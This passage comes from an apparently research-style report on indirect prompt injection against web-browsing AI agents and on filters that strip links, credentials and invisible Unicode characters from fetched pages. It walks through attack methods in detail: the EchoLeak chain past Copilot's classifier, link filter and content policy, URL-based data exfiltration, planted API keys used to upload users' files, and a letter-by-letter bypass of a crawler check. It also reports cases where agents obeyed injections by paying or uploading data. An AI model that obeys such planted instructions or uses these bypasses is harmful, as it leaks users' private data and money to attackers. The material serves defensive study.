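The finished benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages. Of these, 32,187 contain injections from real pages, and 6,488 contain synthetic ones from an older benchmark. The data does not include the total number of pages the agent read, so the benchmark shows what kinds of injection an agent encounters but not how often.

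| Where the injection stands | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paragraph | 11,105 | 28.7% |
| Post or comment by a user | 9,960 | 25.8% |
| Shared document | 8,432 | 21.8% |
| Email or other message | 3,654 | 9.4% |
| Attributes, structured data, hidden form fields and comments | 2,668 | 6.9% |
| Hidden text | 586 | 1.5% |
| Code repositories, footers, tables and other places | 2,270 | 5.9% |

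These findings are almost the opposite of those from the archive. More than half of the injections are in ordinary paragraphs and users' posts, and only 586 pages are labeled "hidden text". When Chen and colleagues sorted the injections by technique, role manipulation was the largest group, with 9,672 pages. Only 17 pages were labeled "encoding obfuscation".

The contrast is partly due to the researchers examining different material. Half of the archive's injections were in headers, but the benchmark has no category for headers and includes many shared documents and messages.

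Another part comes from how the researchers built the benchmark. They wanted to compare detectors on four views of the same page: HTML, Markdown, a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is the structured description that browsers prepare for screen readers. Each injection therefore had to appear in all four. If it did not, they moved it elsewhere on the page and checked again, and after three failures they discarded the page. This removed about 30% of the remaining real pages. Some of the ordinary paragraphs in the table may therefore contain instructions that the original page had hidden.

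These injections seem to have more serious aims than those in the archive. The labels, which language models helped to assign, include 6,887 attempts to obtain private data and 16,707 attempts to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The 6,488 synthetic attacks could account for most of the attempts to obtain data. But even if they all sought unauthorised actions, more than 10,000 such attempts would still come from real pages.

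The injections nevertheless rarely worked in their original form. Chen and colleagues tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks from the benchmark, and the injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model. These rates are close to those in the archive study, even though these agents had tools and the attacks were more varied.

The benchmark also gives an idea of how much a search for English phrases misses, since about 11% of its injections contain no English. In 24.4% of the pages, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because the instruction is in English and the page is not.

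### Why neither collection counts invisible characters

Neither collection can show how often web pages contain invisible characters. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases in ordinary letters, so they would have missed messages written in tag characters and phrases broken up by zero-width characters.

Chen and colleagues required every injection to appear in a screenshot. A message written entirely in tag characters is invisible wherever it is placed on the page, so this requirement excludes the page. A visible sentence with invisible characters between its letters could still qualify, and some of the 17 cases of encoding obfuscation may be of this kind.

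Unit 42 researchers sorted the injections that their company's systems had detected by the technique used to get past a model's safeguards. Social engineering made up 85.2%, and four other named techniques brought the total to 97.9%. The remaining 2% or so includes invisible characters, bidirectional controls and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, so it is a rough upper limit on how common those were among the detected injections.

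Invisible characters are rare among the injections that Unit 42 detected, but its systems may miss them more often than they miss plain sentences. Searching the stored pages for these characters' code points and excluding flag emojis, as Microsoft did with email, would give a more direct count.

At least one real attacker has used them on a web page. The scam page that assembled an instruction with a script also put zero-width characters between the letters of some words and used a right-to-left control character to reverse others. The page contained 24 injection attempts and used many other methods too. The attacker had numbered the methods as layers in the code, apparently hoping one would get past whatever filter the target used.

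### Attempts and confirmed harm

Security companies published several reports in 2026 about injections on live websites. The reports give good evidence that people are trying these attacks, but much weaker evidence that the attacks succeed.

In April, Google described a search of Common Crawl, which adds between two and three billion pages a month. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, used the company's Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then checked the results by hand. Without the later steps, most of the matches would have been false alarms, because security articles and research papers quote the same phrases. Another difficulty is that some instructions to AI agents are benign. Unit 42's article, for example, opens with a visible directive for agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes.

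Most of the instructions Google found were pranks or were meant to influence summaries, promote businesses or keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that sends an endless stream of text. A smaller number were malicious but crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google did not find significant numbers of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

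The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the counts, so this could be a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint published similar findings in the same week. Forcepoint also found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns, though it saw the same templates on several domains.

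Unit 42's findings are more alarming. In its data, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), but 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data and 9.5% aimed to get past AI systems that moderate content. But Unit 42 rates severity by what would happen if an agent obeyed the injection, so a short comment that tells an AI to delete its database gets the highest rating even if no agent would comply.

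The injections were also hidden less often than in the archive study, with 37.8% in plain view. One of these, in the footer of a website impersonating a betting company, recommended the site to AI systems as the official one.

The scam page with 24 attempts advertised military sunglasses at a fake discount. It contained hidden instructions for AI ad checkers to approve it. Unit 42 considers this the first reported real-world injection against such a system, but knew of no confirmed case of the method working on a deployed ad checker. Other sites tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 through PayPal. These attempts are not evidence that anyone lost money.

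Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closer to measuring the danger because the company tested two live campaigns on agents. The first used fake documentation for a Python package. The attackers wrote in its structured data that a missing licence was causing an error and that a developer could fix it by buying a $3 key. They repeated this in text placed off-screen. Zscaler suggests that some agents may trust structured data more than ordinary page text.

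The company built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit and no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them (15%) paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a larger share than the success rates in the other tests would suggest, though the figures are not directly comparable because this one counts models and the others count runs or tasks. The attack was also better designed, since it presented the payment as a step towards completing the agent's task instead of telling the agent to abandon the task.

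The second campaign used a fake site imitating DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed AI systems to rank the fake site first and describe it as the official one. When Zscaler gave the 26 models the real site for comparison, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

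The payments took place in a sandbox, although Zscaler describes its results as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency address on the documentation site had received real money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so those payments probably came from earlier schemes. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

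Unit 42 and Zscaler partly describe the same operation, because the running-shoe site on Unit 42's list is one of the sites that Zscaler linked to the fake documentation through a shared GitHub account.

Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler describe no confirmed victims whose agents obeyed instructions in a web page. This is weak evidence that there are none, because a scan of websites can find an instruction but can't show whether an agent followed it. Only the user, the agent's developer or the payment company would have a record of that. A site can also show the injection only to the agents it targets and send a harmless page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

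## What do links and credentials in retrieved text make possible?

An injected instruction often needs a link or a credential to do serious damage. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to an online service who is making a request. Links and credentials have recognisable formats, so a fast filter can search a page for them without interpreting the surrounding text. But both are common on harmless pages. Also, two of the best-documented attacks on AI assistants sent data out through a service that the victim's software trusted.

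### Where a link leads, and what its address carries

A link in a fetched page can lead the agent to another page, which may contain a scam or a stronger injection. The link's address can also carry the user's private data to whoever runs the linked site.

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise links to harmful pages. The researchers collected real malicious websites from public blocklists and disguised the addresses, which is easy because a site's owner can add almost any words to its address. Some disguises contained the name of a well-known site, and others a phrase such as "this is a popular food delivery service". The 12 models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the disguised addresses, although the researchers had told the models to watch for attacks.

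These rates probably overstate the danger for a current agent. The models are old, and when a model accepted less than about 10% of the addresses on a topic, the researchers rewrote them to make acceptance more likely. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the lowest rate, the rewriting raised the average from about 14% to 32.9%. The addresses also came from the user, so the test does not show how models treat links they find in a web page.

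An address can leak data even if the page behind it is empty. When software requests an address, the server receives the whole address and commonly keeps it in a log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Suppose an injected instruction makes an agent request this made-up address:

`pictures.example/logo.png?note=BLUE-TEAPOT`

"BLUE-TEAPOT" stands for private information the agent has access to, such as a document's title. The server may return an ordinary logo, but the server's owner can now read "BLUE-TEAPOT" in its log.

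The fetched page contained only the start of the address and an instruction to add the private data, which the model did after reading the page. A boundary filter can therefore catch the instruction or the suspicious address, but not the private data as it leaves.

The request can happen without the user noticing. *Takedown* (2025) examined coding agents and found one whose built-in fetch tool did not ask for approval, even though the agent's context included the files the user had open. Chat windows often load images automatically, and messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a preview of a link as soon as it appears in a message. According to the security company PromptArmor, a link written by an agent can therefore leak data before anyone clicks it.

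Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, put instructions of this kind into a page's title, description, body or link text, then asked a small model with a secret in its context to summarise the page. The model sent a request to the researchers' server in 88% of 480 runs. This is far above the 0.49% to 4.00% that Chen and colleagues measured for agents facing injections from real pages, but the *Silent Egress* test made the attack easy by using a weak model with almost no system prompt. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary looked harmless, so a user who checked only the summary would have missed the attack.

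### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs's report. The attacker sent the email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about their work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the email's instructions led it to put private data into a web address. Three safeguards meant to prevent such a leak failed.

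Microsoft had a boundary filter, a classifier that checked incoming content for prompt injection. It would have flagged a direct command to Copilot to ignore its instructions, but it missed the email because the attackers wrote it as an ordinary work request to the human recipient. They also included a line asking that the email not be mentioned, so that Copilot's answer would not reveal the source of the instructions.

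Copilot also removed external links from its answers, but only those in the usual form for Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In that form, the address comes straight after the link text. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line further down, and links written that way stayed in the answer.

The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attackers made Copilot write an image instead, which browsers load automatically.

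The last safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. It blocked images from the attackers' server, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other addresses. The attackers put their own address inside a request to that service, which passed the data to them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and announced it on 11 June, saying it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Rehberger had shown his attack on Copilot the year before, so it is doubtful that EchoLeak was the first real-world exploit of its kind, as Reddy and Gujral call it. In early 2023, Rehberger had also reported a leak from ChatGPT that needed no click, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

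Microsoft could fix two of the three failures by adding the missing form of link to its filter and taking the Teams service off the list. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips such links and embedded images from incoming content, which moves part of the check to the point where content is retrieved. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because an attacker can phrase a work request in endless ways.

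### How link checks work

A link check starts by parsing the address, or splitting it into its parts. In the made-up address `city-library.example.book-returns.example/renew`, the registered domain is `book-returns.example`, and its owner chose everything before it. A parser identifies the registered domain correctly every time, so imitations of well-known names should not fool a few lines of code, though they fooled models in about 61% of the tests by Kong and colleagues. The code still needs a way to judge whether `book-returns.example` is safe.

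HTML stores a link's target separately from its visible text, so a page can display "city-library.example" and link to somewhere else. A filter can compare the two if it runs before the page is converted to plain text, which usually removes the target. Most links cannot be checked this way because their text is something like "read more" and contains no domain. Many newsletters also send their links through a tracking service, so a mismatch is often harmless.

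A server can also redirect the software to another address. The filter then has to follow every redirect to find the final page, and each one takes another network request. OpenAI cites redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a link to a well-known site can forward visitors to an attacker's site.

Reputation lists record domains already reported as malicious. Looking up a domain is fast, but one registered this morning won't be on the list, and a respectable site hacked yesterday may not be either. Hacked sites are one of the seven categories in Kong and colleagues' collection. The Teams service used in EchoLeak would have passed any reputation check.

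OpenAI now uses a different test for ChatGPT. Its crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records public web addresses. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If it has, the address is unlikely to contain this user's data. If it hasn't, the agent has to try another source or the user sees a warning. The address with "BLUE-TEAPOT" in it would fail, and so would a trusted site's address with stolen data added to the end. OpenAI uses the same check for bookmarks in its browser and searches by its research agent.

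This check runs when the agent makes a request, after the model has read the page, so it complements a boundary filter. Rehberger first described a way around it in 2023. An attacker can publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, wait for the crawler to find them, and instruct the agent to spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages in order. Each address is public and contains no private data, so the check allows it, but the attacker can read the secret from the order of the visits. Embrace The Red suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make this harder. OpenAI also warns that the check guarantees nothing about the linked page's content.

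### What tests of link checks have measured

Kong and colleagues built a filter by training a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled addresses, half of them harmless. On nine topics that were not in the training data, training reduced the share of disguised addresses the model accepted from about 98% to about 17%. The filter caught every malicious address on four of those topics, but it still accepted 61% of those about music and 70% of those about weather.

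These tests contained only malicious addresses, so they give no false-positive rate. A filter that rejected every link would have had a perfect score.

Lan and colleagues tested simpler rules on the requests their agent tried to send. One rule blocked numeric addresses, unusual domain endings such as ".xyz", and addresses containing words such as "steal" or "collect". It stopped every attempt in 30 runs. But the example attack address in the paper contains the word "collect", and the attacker's domain was "evil-collector.net", so the rule was almost certain to work. They did not measure how many harmless addresses the rule would block, such as one for a museum's "collections" page.

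### Keys that people leak by accident

Developers sometimes leave working keys in a page's HTML or scripts, where any visitor can read them. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, which makes the secret-scanning tool TruffleHog, searched for such keys in the December 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, which covers 2.67 billion pages. The company found 11,908 different keys and passwords that still worked. Together they appeared on 2.76 million pages, because 63% of them occurred on more than one page. One key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times.

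About one page in 970 therefore contained a working credential. In the later snapshot that Khodayari and colleagues searched, about 8 pages per million contained an injection, so working credentials were roughly 130 times as common. If a filter treated every credential as a sign of attack, nearly all its alarms would be for credentials that developers had exposed by accident.

An agent that finds a leaked key might still copy it into code or use it to enter someone else's account. A link can also work as a key. Willison (2026) notes that OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that need no login. If an injection makes an agent leak one of these links, the attacker can download the file.

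### Keys that attackers plant

An attacker can also supply a key for the agent to use. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* described an attack on Claude's tool for running code. By default, that tool could connect only to a short list of domains, which were mostly sources of software packages but included Anthropic's developer API, which accepts file uploads. In the demonstration, a document contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. When a user asked for a summary of the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to that account. The documented limit for each upload was 30 MB.

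The attack worked at first, but Claude often refused later attempts, apparently because the key was readable. Encoding the key did not reliably help, but surrounding the instructions with harmless code did. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as outside the scope of its security programme, but said five days later that this had been a mistake.

In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same method worked on Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The instructions were written in white one-point text in a Word document. They made the agent upload the largest file it could find, a loan estimate containing parts of social security numbers, without asking the user for approval. The main demonstration used the small model Claude Haiku, but a second one succeeded with the more resistant Opus 4.5.

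Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* confirms that the upload got through because the software controlling outgoing traffic checked only the destination, which was Anthropic itself. Anthropic's fix accepts a request only if it carries the session's own credential.

A boundary filter could have stopped the upload in this form by removing the attacker's key, which had to reach the model as part of the document. Removing keys would rarely affect ordinary users, since their documents seldom need to contain a working one. A link check would not have helped, because the address was genuine.

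### Keys that defenders set as traps

Defenders sometimes leave fake keys where an intruder might look. No legitimate user has a reason to try one, so any attempt to use it reveals an intruder. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea to the security researcher Spitzner, who called such fake accounts, files, database records and credentials "honeytokens". An online service called Canarytokens later made them easy to create.

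Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested fake keys as traps for agents acting as intruders. A small model had to export protected records from a mock service, with 20 attempts at each of three versions. The first version exposed the real key on a debugging page, and the agent succeeded every time. The second removed that page, and the agent failed every time. In the third, the page displayed a fake key. The agent again failed every time, but the service identified it and cut it off in 19 of the 20 attempts. The fake key therefore helped with detection, but closing the leak was already enough to prevent the export. In an earlier trial, a larger model ignored fake keys placed elsewhere on the service and went straight to the real one.

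Traps can also catch agents with legitimate tasks. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, one such agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, chose the fake key instead and lost its access. In a trial with another model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key but did not use it. These few trials show only that the mistake is possible. A boundary filter that removed keys from fetched pages would prevent it.

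Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, use the idea the other way round and put fake keys into the agent's own context. If one appears in the agent's output, an injection has probably succeeded. With m real keys and k fake ones, an attacker who picks one at random triggers the alarm with probability

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector misses a fake key that has leaked. With one real key, three fake ones and a perfect detector, the probability is 75%. It can fall to nothing if the context reveals which key is real, for example through a label that connects it to a particular tool.

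### How secret scanners work

The simplest method is to search for known formats. Many services issue keys with a fixed length and a standard prefix, so a scanner can use one pattern for each type. TruffleHog found 219 types of secret in Common Crawl. This method misses ordinary passwords and keys in formats the scanner has no pattern for.

A scanner can also look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

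H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. In "banana", half the letters are a, a third are n and a sixth are b, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.333 × 1.585 + 0.167 × 2.585, or about 1.46 bits. In "q7xK2v", all six characters are different, so the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. "Planet" has the same entropy because its six letters are also all different. The formula measures how evenly the characters are distributed, not whether they form a word.

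Scanners therefore apply the measure only to longer strings, where words repeat letters and random keys mostly do not. Lan and colleagues' check blocks any value longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0. It would miss the dummy key in their own worked example, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, which scores only about 3.85. It would also miss any key written in hexadecimal, which can never exceed 4.0 because there are only 16 digits. A lower threshold would catch more keys but also more of the long random-looking codes that websites put into ordinary addresses.

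Live verification is the most precise method. The scanner tries each possible key on the service that issued it and reports only those that work, which removes expired keys and the sample keys in documentation. Leon notes that strings which looked like secrets but failed this test far outnumbered the 11,908 live ones. Verification can be too slow for a filter that has to be fast, because every candidate needs a request to an outside service. It also can't distinguish a leaked key from one planted by an attacker, because the planted key also works, and trying a decoy key could alert its owner.

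### What tests of secret scanners have measured

Leon's search used real web pages, but it gives neither recall nor a false-positive rate. It counted only the keys that TruffleHog recognised and could verify, so the number it missed is unknown.

Chauhan and Revankar measured how well plain text matching finds credentials in a model's output. The false-positive rate was 8%, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1, was 0.51. They do not report recall for this method, but it would be about 37% if half the test cases were attacks. Looser matching improved F1 to 0.62 but raised the false-positive rate to 11%. Matching fails when the model encodes or rewrites the secret before sending it.

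In the test by Lan and colleagues, no data leaked while the entropy check was on, but the agent did not try to send anything in any of the 30 runs, so the result is not evidence that the check works. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such a check is active, but they do not explain how the model would know about the check.

Another tested attack splits a secret into four pieces and sends each in a separate request. A four-character piece is too short for the entropy check or to match a known key format. Splitting lowered the attack's success rate from about 99% to 77%, but it also cut the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable private data from 96.7% to 26.3%. An attacker could split a planted key across a web page in a similar way.

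Apart from Leon's count, these tests checked addresses supplied by a user, text written by a model or requests sent by an agent. None of them measured how many malicious links or planted keys a filter would catch in pages an agent fetches, or how many harmless pages it would flag.

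## What can a filter strip from a page without damaging it?

Simple rules can remove much of what attackers hide in a page before any model reads the text. But harmless pages also contain invisible characters and hidden elements, and deleting them all changes words in some languages and removes useful parts of many pages.

### The order of the steps

A rule-based filter can be as short as this:

```
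page = parse_html(decode(response))
page = drop_unrendered(page)
text = normalise(extract_text(page))
text, warnings = check_invisible(text)
text = normalise(text)

if warnings are serious or classifier(text) finds an injection:
    block or flag the page
else:
    send text to the model
```

The first line turns the server's bytes into characters and the characters into page elements. It also replaces HTML's character references, such as `&#8203;` for the zero width space, with the characters they stand for. A filter that searched the undecoded HTML for the zero width space would miss it, and the text extractor would then put the character into the model's input. The Unicode Consortium warns about this kind of gap, in which a security module misses prohibited text in an alternative form and a later module accepts it.

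The filter has to drop hidden elements before it extracts the text, because extraction discards the styling that shows they are hidden. It also has to delete invisible characters before the classifier runs. If a filter searches for "funding" first, it misses the word when an invisible character splits it, and deleting that character afterwards restores the word for the model.

Normalisation gives each character a single stored form. Unicode can store "é" as one code point or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the usual form, NFC, uses the single code point. The pseudocode normalises twice because an invisible character between the "e" and the accent prevents them from combining until the filter has removed it.

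The classifier and the model must receive the same text. If the classifier checks a cleaned copy but the agent's software passes on the original, a message in tag characters will be missing from the copy but still reach the model. The filter should also not fetch the page again, because a website can send a different page to each visitor. If the agent works in a browser, the filter has to run after the page's scripts, which can add an instruction that was not in the original HTML.

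### Dropping what a browser would not show

Text extraction gives little protection. Saxton's fake page about bin collections contained six planted instructions, and four of them reached the model. In an earlier test, hidden text got through every extractor Saxton tried.

Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, from a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, the model gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton then confirmed that there were no new files, tasks, emails or agents. The test used only one page, so it is weak evidence about differently worded attacks. A filter that considered the styling could have removed three of the four instructions, leaving only the visible note.

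Converting a page to plain text also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. This may be why models in the trial by Khodayari and colleagues followed injections more often in plain text than in HTML.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) distinguishes elements that users cannot see at all from text displayed in tiny or nearly invisible type. A filter can remove the fully hidden elements with a simple rule. For tiny or faint text, it needs a size or contrast threshold, and a strict one would also remove the small grey print in which companies often put their terms and conditions.

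A filter that reads only the HTML may also be unable to tell which text is hidden. A page can keep its styling in a separate file, so the HTML may contain only `<p class="note">`, with nothing to show that the browser hides this paragraph. The filter can find out by loading the page in a browser, but that takes much longer than reading the HTML.

Many hidden elements are useful. A help page may hide each answer until the reader clicks the question, and an agent would miss the answer if the filter removed it. Alternative text describes images, and accessibility labels describe what icon-only buttons do. An agent that works from the accessibility tree needs those labels to operate the page.

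### Normalising without changing the meaning

A stronger form of normalisation, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants with ordinary characters. For example, it turns the bold letters used in mathematics into plain ones, so an attacker cannot use them to hide a word from a phrase list. But it also turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that such replacements can change the meaning of text, especially in mathematics, but recommends temporary conversion to NFKC for loose matching. A filter can therefore check an NFKC copy as well as the text it sends to the model.

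Neither form removes zero-width characters or tag characters, so a filter that only normalises will let them through. NFKC also does not change letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, such as the Cyrillic "а". For these, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) provides a separate method, which removes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike to produce a "skeleton". The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its two a's are Latin or Cyrillic.

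A filter can compare the skeletons of a page's words with those of the phrases it is looking for, but skeletons are only for comparison. The method replaces the digit 1 with the letter l, for example, so sending the result to the model would corrupt every price or date containing a 1.

### Invisible characters that belong in the text

In Persian, one invisible character can distinguish two words. The Unicode Consortium gives this example:

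| Stored characters | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Noon, Alef, Meem, Heh, zero width non-joiner, Alef, Farsi Yeh | "a letter" |
| Noon, Alef, Meem, Heh, Alef, Farsi Yeh | "names" |

A filter that deletes every zero-width character can change the meaning of Persian text. The zero-width non-joiner is invisible, but it keeps the character Heh from connecting to the Alef after it, so readers can see the difference. Without it, the Persian word for "a letter" (as in correspondence) becomes the word for "names". The result is still a correct word, so the model and the user may both miss the change.

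Several Indic scripts also need these characters. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner. The Sinhala name for Sri Lanka contains a zero width joiner (U+200D), which marks a closer connection between the characters on either side, and removing it gives "Sri" a shape readers would not accept. A model might still recognise the name, but the misspelling could end up in anything it copies from the page.

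Emoji use the same joiner. UnicodeFYI's *Zero Width Joiner (ZWJ)* gives the example of a man working at a laptop, which is stored as a man, a joiner and a laptop. Without the joiner, the emoji appears as two separate pictures. The flag of Scotland is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for the country, so deleting them leaves a plain black flag. Variation selectors determine whether some symbols appear as coloured emoji or as plain text. They also preserve different forms of some Chinese characters that normalisation would otherwise merge.

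Arabic and Hebrew pages contain direction marks, which determine where numbers, punctuation and foreign words appear in a line. A model reads the characters in their stored order, so it probably loses little when a filter removes these marks. But if the agent copies the filtered text into a document, parts of the line may appear in the wrong order. Other direction controls come in pairs that open and close a stretch of text, and the Unicode Consortium warns that editing can leave one without the other.

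The invisible character U+FEFF often appears at the start of a file, where it tells software how the file stores its characters. Programs should remove it there before processing the text. A filter that treated it as suspicious in that position would flag many harmless files.

### Allowing characters only in valid sequences

Instead of deleting every invisible character, a filter can keep those that stand where they have a purpose. For the non-joiner in Arabic script, the Unicode Consortium's rule has this pattern:

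LJ T\* ZWNJ T\* RJ

ZWNJ is the zero width non-joiner. LJ is a letter that can connect to the next one, RJ is a letter that can connect to the one before, and T\* is any number of marks that do not affect the connection. In the Persian word for "a letter" (the kind sent by mail), Heh can connect to the next letter and Alef can connect to the one before, so the filter keeps the non-joiner between them. The "n" and "d" in "funding" never connect, so the filter removes a non-joiner between them. Separate rules for Indic scripts allow joiners after the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

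The Consortium wrote these rules for identifiers, such as domain names and variable names in programs, so a filter for whole pages needs exceptions. The rules reject the joiner in emoji, so the filter also needs the Consortium's lists of valid emoji sequences. The rules also have no exception for teaching material, such as a page that uses joiners to show the different shapes of a single Arabic letter.

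| Text on the page | After deleting every invisible character | After allowing only valid sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Persian word for "a letter" | "names" | Unchanged |
| "funding" with a non-joiner inside | "funding" | "funding" |
| Man working at a laptop | A man and a laptop | Unchanged |
| Flag of Scotland | Black flag | Unchanged |
| "Reply VIOLET" in tag characters | Removed | Removed |

In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (March 2026) proposed a broader set of tests for the Unicode standard. They were responding to other organisations' plans to store metadata in variation selectors, and they also named prompt injection as a risk. They would treat an invisible character as misplaced if, for example, it is a tag character outside a valid emoji, a variation selector without a suitable character before it,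 or a repeat of the invisible character before it. They propose that software show a missing-character symbol for a misplaced character instead of silently ignoring it.

Together, these rules destroy messages in zero-width binary, which encodes the letter R as five zero width spaces and three non-joiners. On an English page, the joiner rule removes the three non-joiners. The five remaining spaces show only how many zeros the code contained, and the test for repeated characters catches four of those spaces.

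Variation selectors are harder to handle. In a run of 12 selectors after a visible letter, the last 11 would count as misplaced under the proposal. But an attacker could instead put one selector after each of 12 letters, and none would count as misplaced. The proposal allows a selector after any suitable character, even if the combination has no meaning yet, because a later version of Unicode may give it one.

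A filter can close this gap by allowing only the combinations on the Consortium's lists, but someone has to keep the lists up to date. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0*, the version planned for September 2026 adds 27 combinations for Chinese strokes and mathematical symbols and revises the requirements for variation selectors.

Even valid sequences can carry a little hidden information. In Tamil, joiners have a visible effect in only one case, but the Consortium's general rules allow them in many other places. An attacker could encode one bit at each of those places by adding a joiner or leaving it out. A filter can prevent this by allowing joiners in Tamil only in the one sequence that needs them.

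The filter must also decide when to raise an alarm. A single zero-width space is weak evidence of an attack, so the filter can reasonably remove it and continue. A run of 96 zero-width characters in an English sentence is much more suspicious. Graves recommends stripping tag characters and looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce, because removing all zero-width characters would damage Indic text and emoji. But if websites start to store metadata in variation selectors, long runs of these will also appear on harmless pages.

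### What clean-up achieved in a test

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how much cleaning up a page's HTML and characters reduces attacks. The test system searches a collection of pages and gives a language model the five passages that best match a question. The collection contained 6,200 pages written in the style of social media, each with an instruction in one of five places. About half of the instructions were hidden and the rest were visible. The study used four open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and their prompt already told them not to follow instructions in the retrieved text.

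The HTML clean-up removed hidden elements and risky attributes. The character clean-up applied NFKC Unicode normalization and stripped invisible characters. A third measure left the page unchanged and required the model to support every sentence of its answer with a citation. The table shows how often the models followed the planted instruction.

| Place of the instruction | No measures | HTML clean-up | Character clean-up | Both, plus citations |
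|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden inline text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each kind of clean-up worked only on the attacks it was designed for. The HTML step did not remove instructions in visible text, which may explain why the models still followed about 10% of the instructions in the first three rows. It also had almost no effect on accessibility labels, perhaps because the cleaning program keeps them for screen readers.

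The low figures in the last column partly reflect the citation rule. Guo and Wei do not give the rate for the two clean-up steps without it, but the table allows a rough estimate. If each step works as well in combination as it does separately, the rate would be about 10%, the average of the lower single-step figure in each row. Clean-up would then prevent about 60% of the successful attacks, and the citation rule would prevent about half of the rest.

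A program judged whether the model had obeyed. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the program had 92% precision and 89% recall, so grading errors cannot explain the large differences in the table.

The two clean-up steps together did little damage. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points. Search results also became slightly worse, with the usual score for how near the top the first relevant result appears falling from 0.462 to 0.450, where 1 is perfect. But Guo and Wei do not report results by language, so readers cannot tell from these averages how much the steps damaged Persian or Malayalam pages, where deleting joiners does the most harm.

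Clean-up was also fast. Without it, the system took a median of 1,005 milliseconds to answer a question. Character clean-up added 5 milliseconds and HTML clean-up added 31, of which 13 came from the stage that processes the pages. Most of the rest came from the model taking longer to write its answer. For the slowest 5% of questions, HTML clean-up added at least 154 milliseconds to a total of about two seconds. Checking joiners in context should add little time, since the Unicode Consortium points out that these characters are rare and a program seldom has to apply the rules.

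### Instructions in ordinary words

Guo and Wei also examined the attacks that still succeeded after clean-up. In 49% of them, the instruction was in the visible body of the page. Another 31% used invisible or look-alike characters inside code blocks, which the character clean-up sometimes left unchanged. In the remaining 20%, the user's question resembled the task the attacker wanted the model to carry out.

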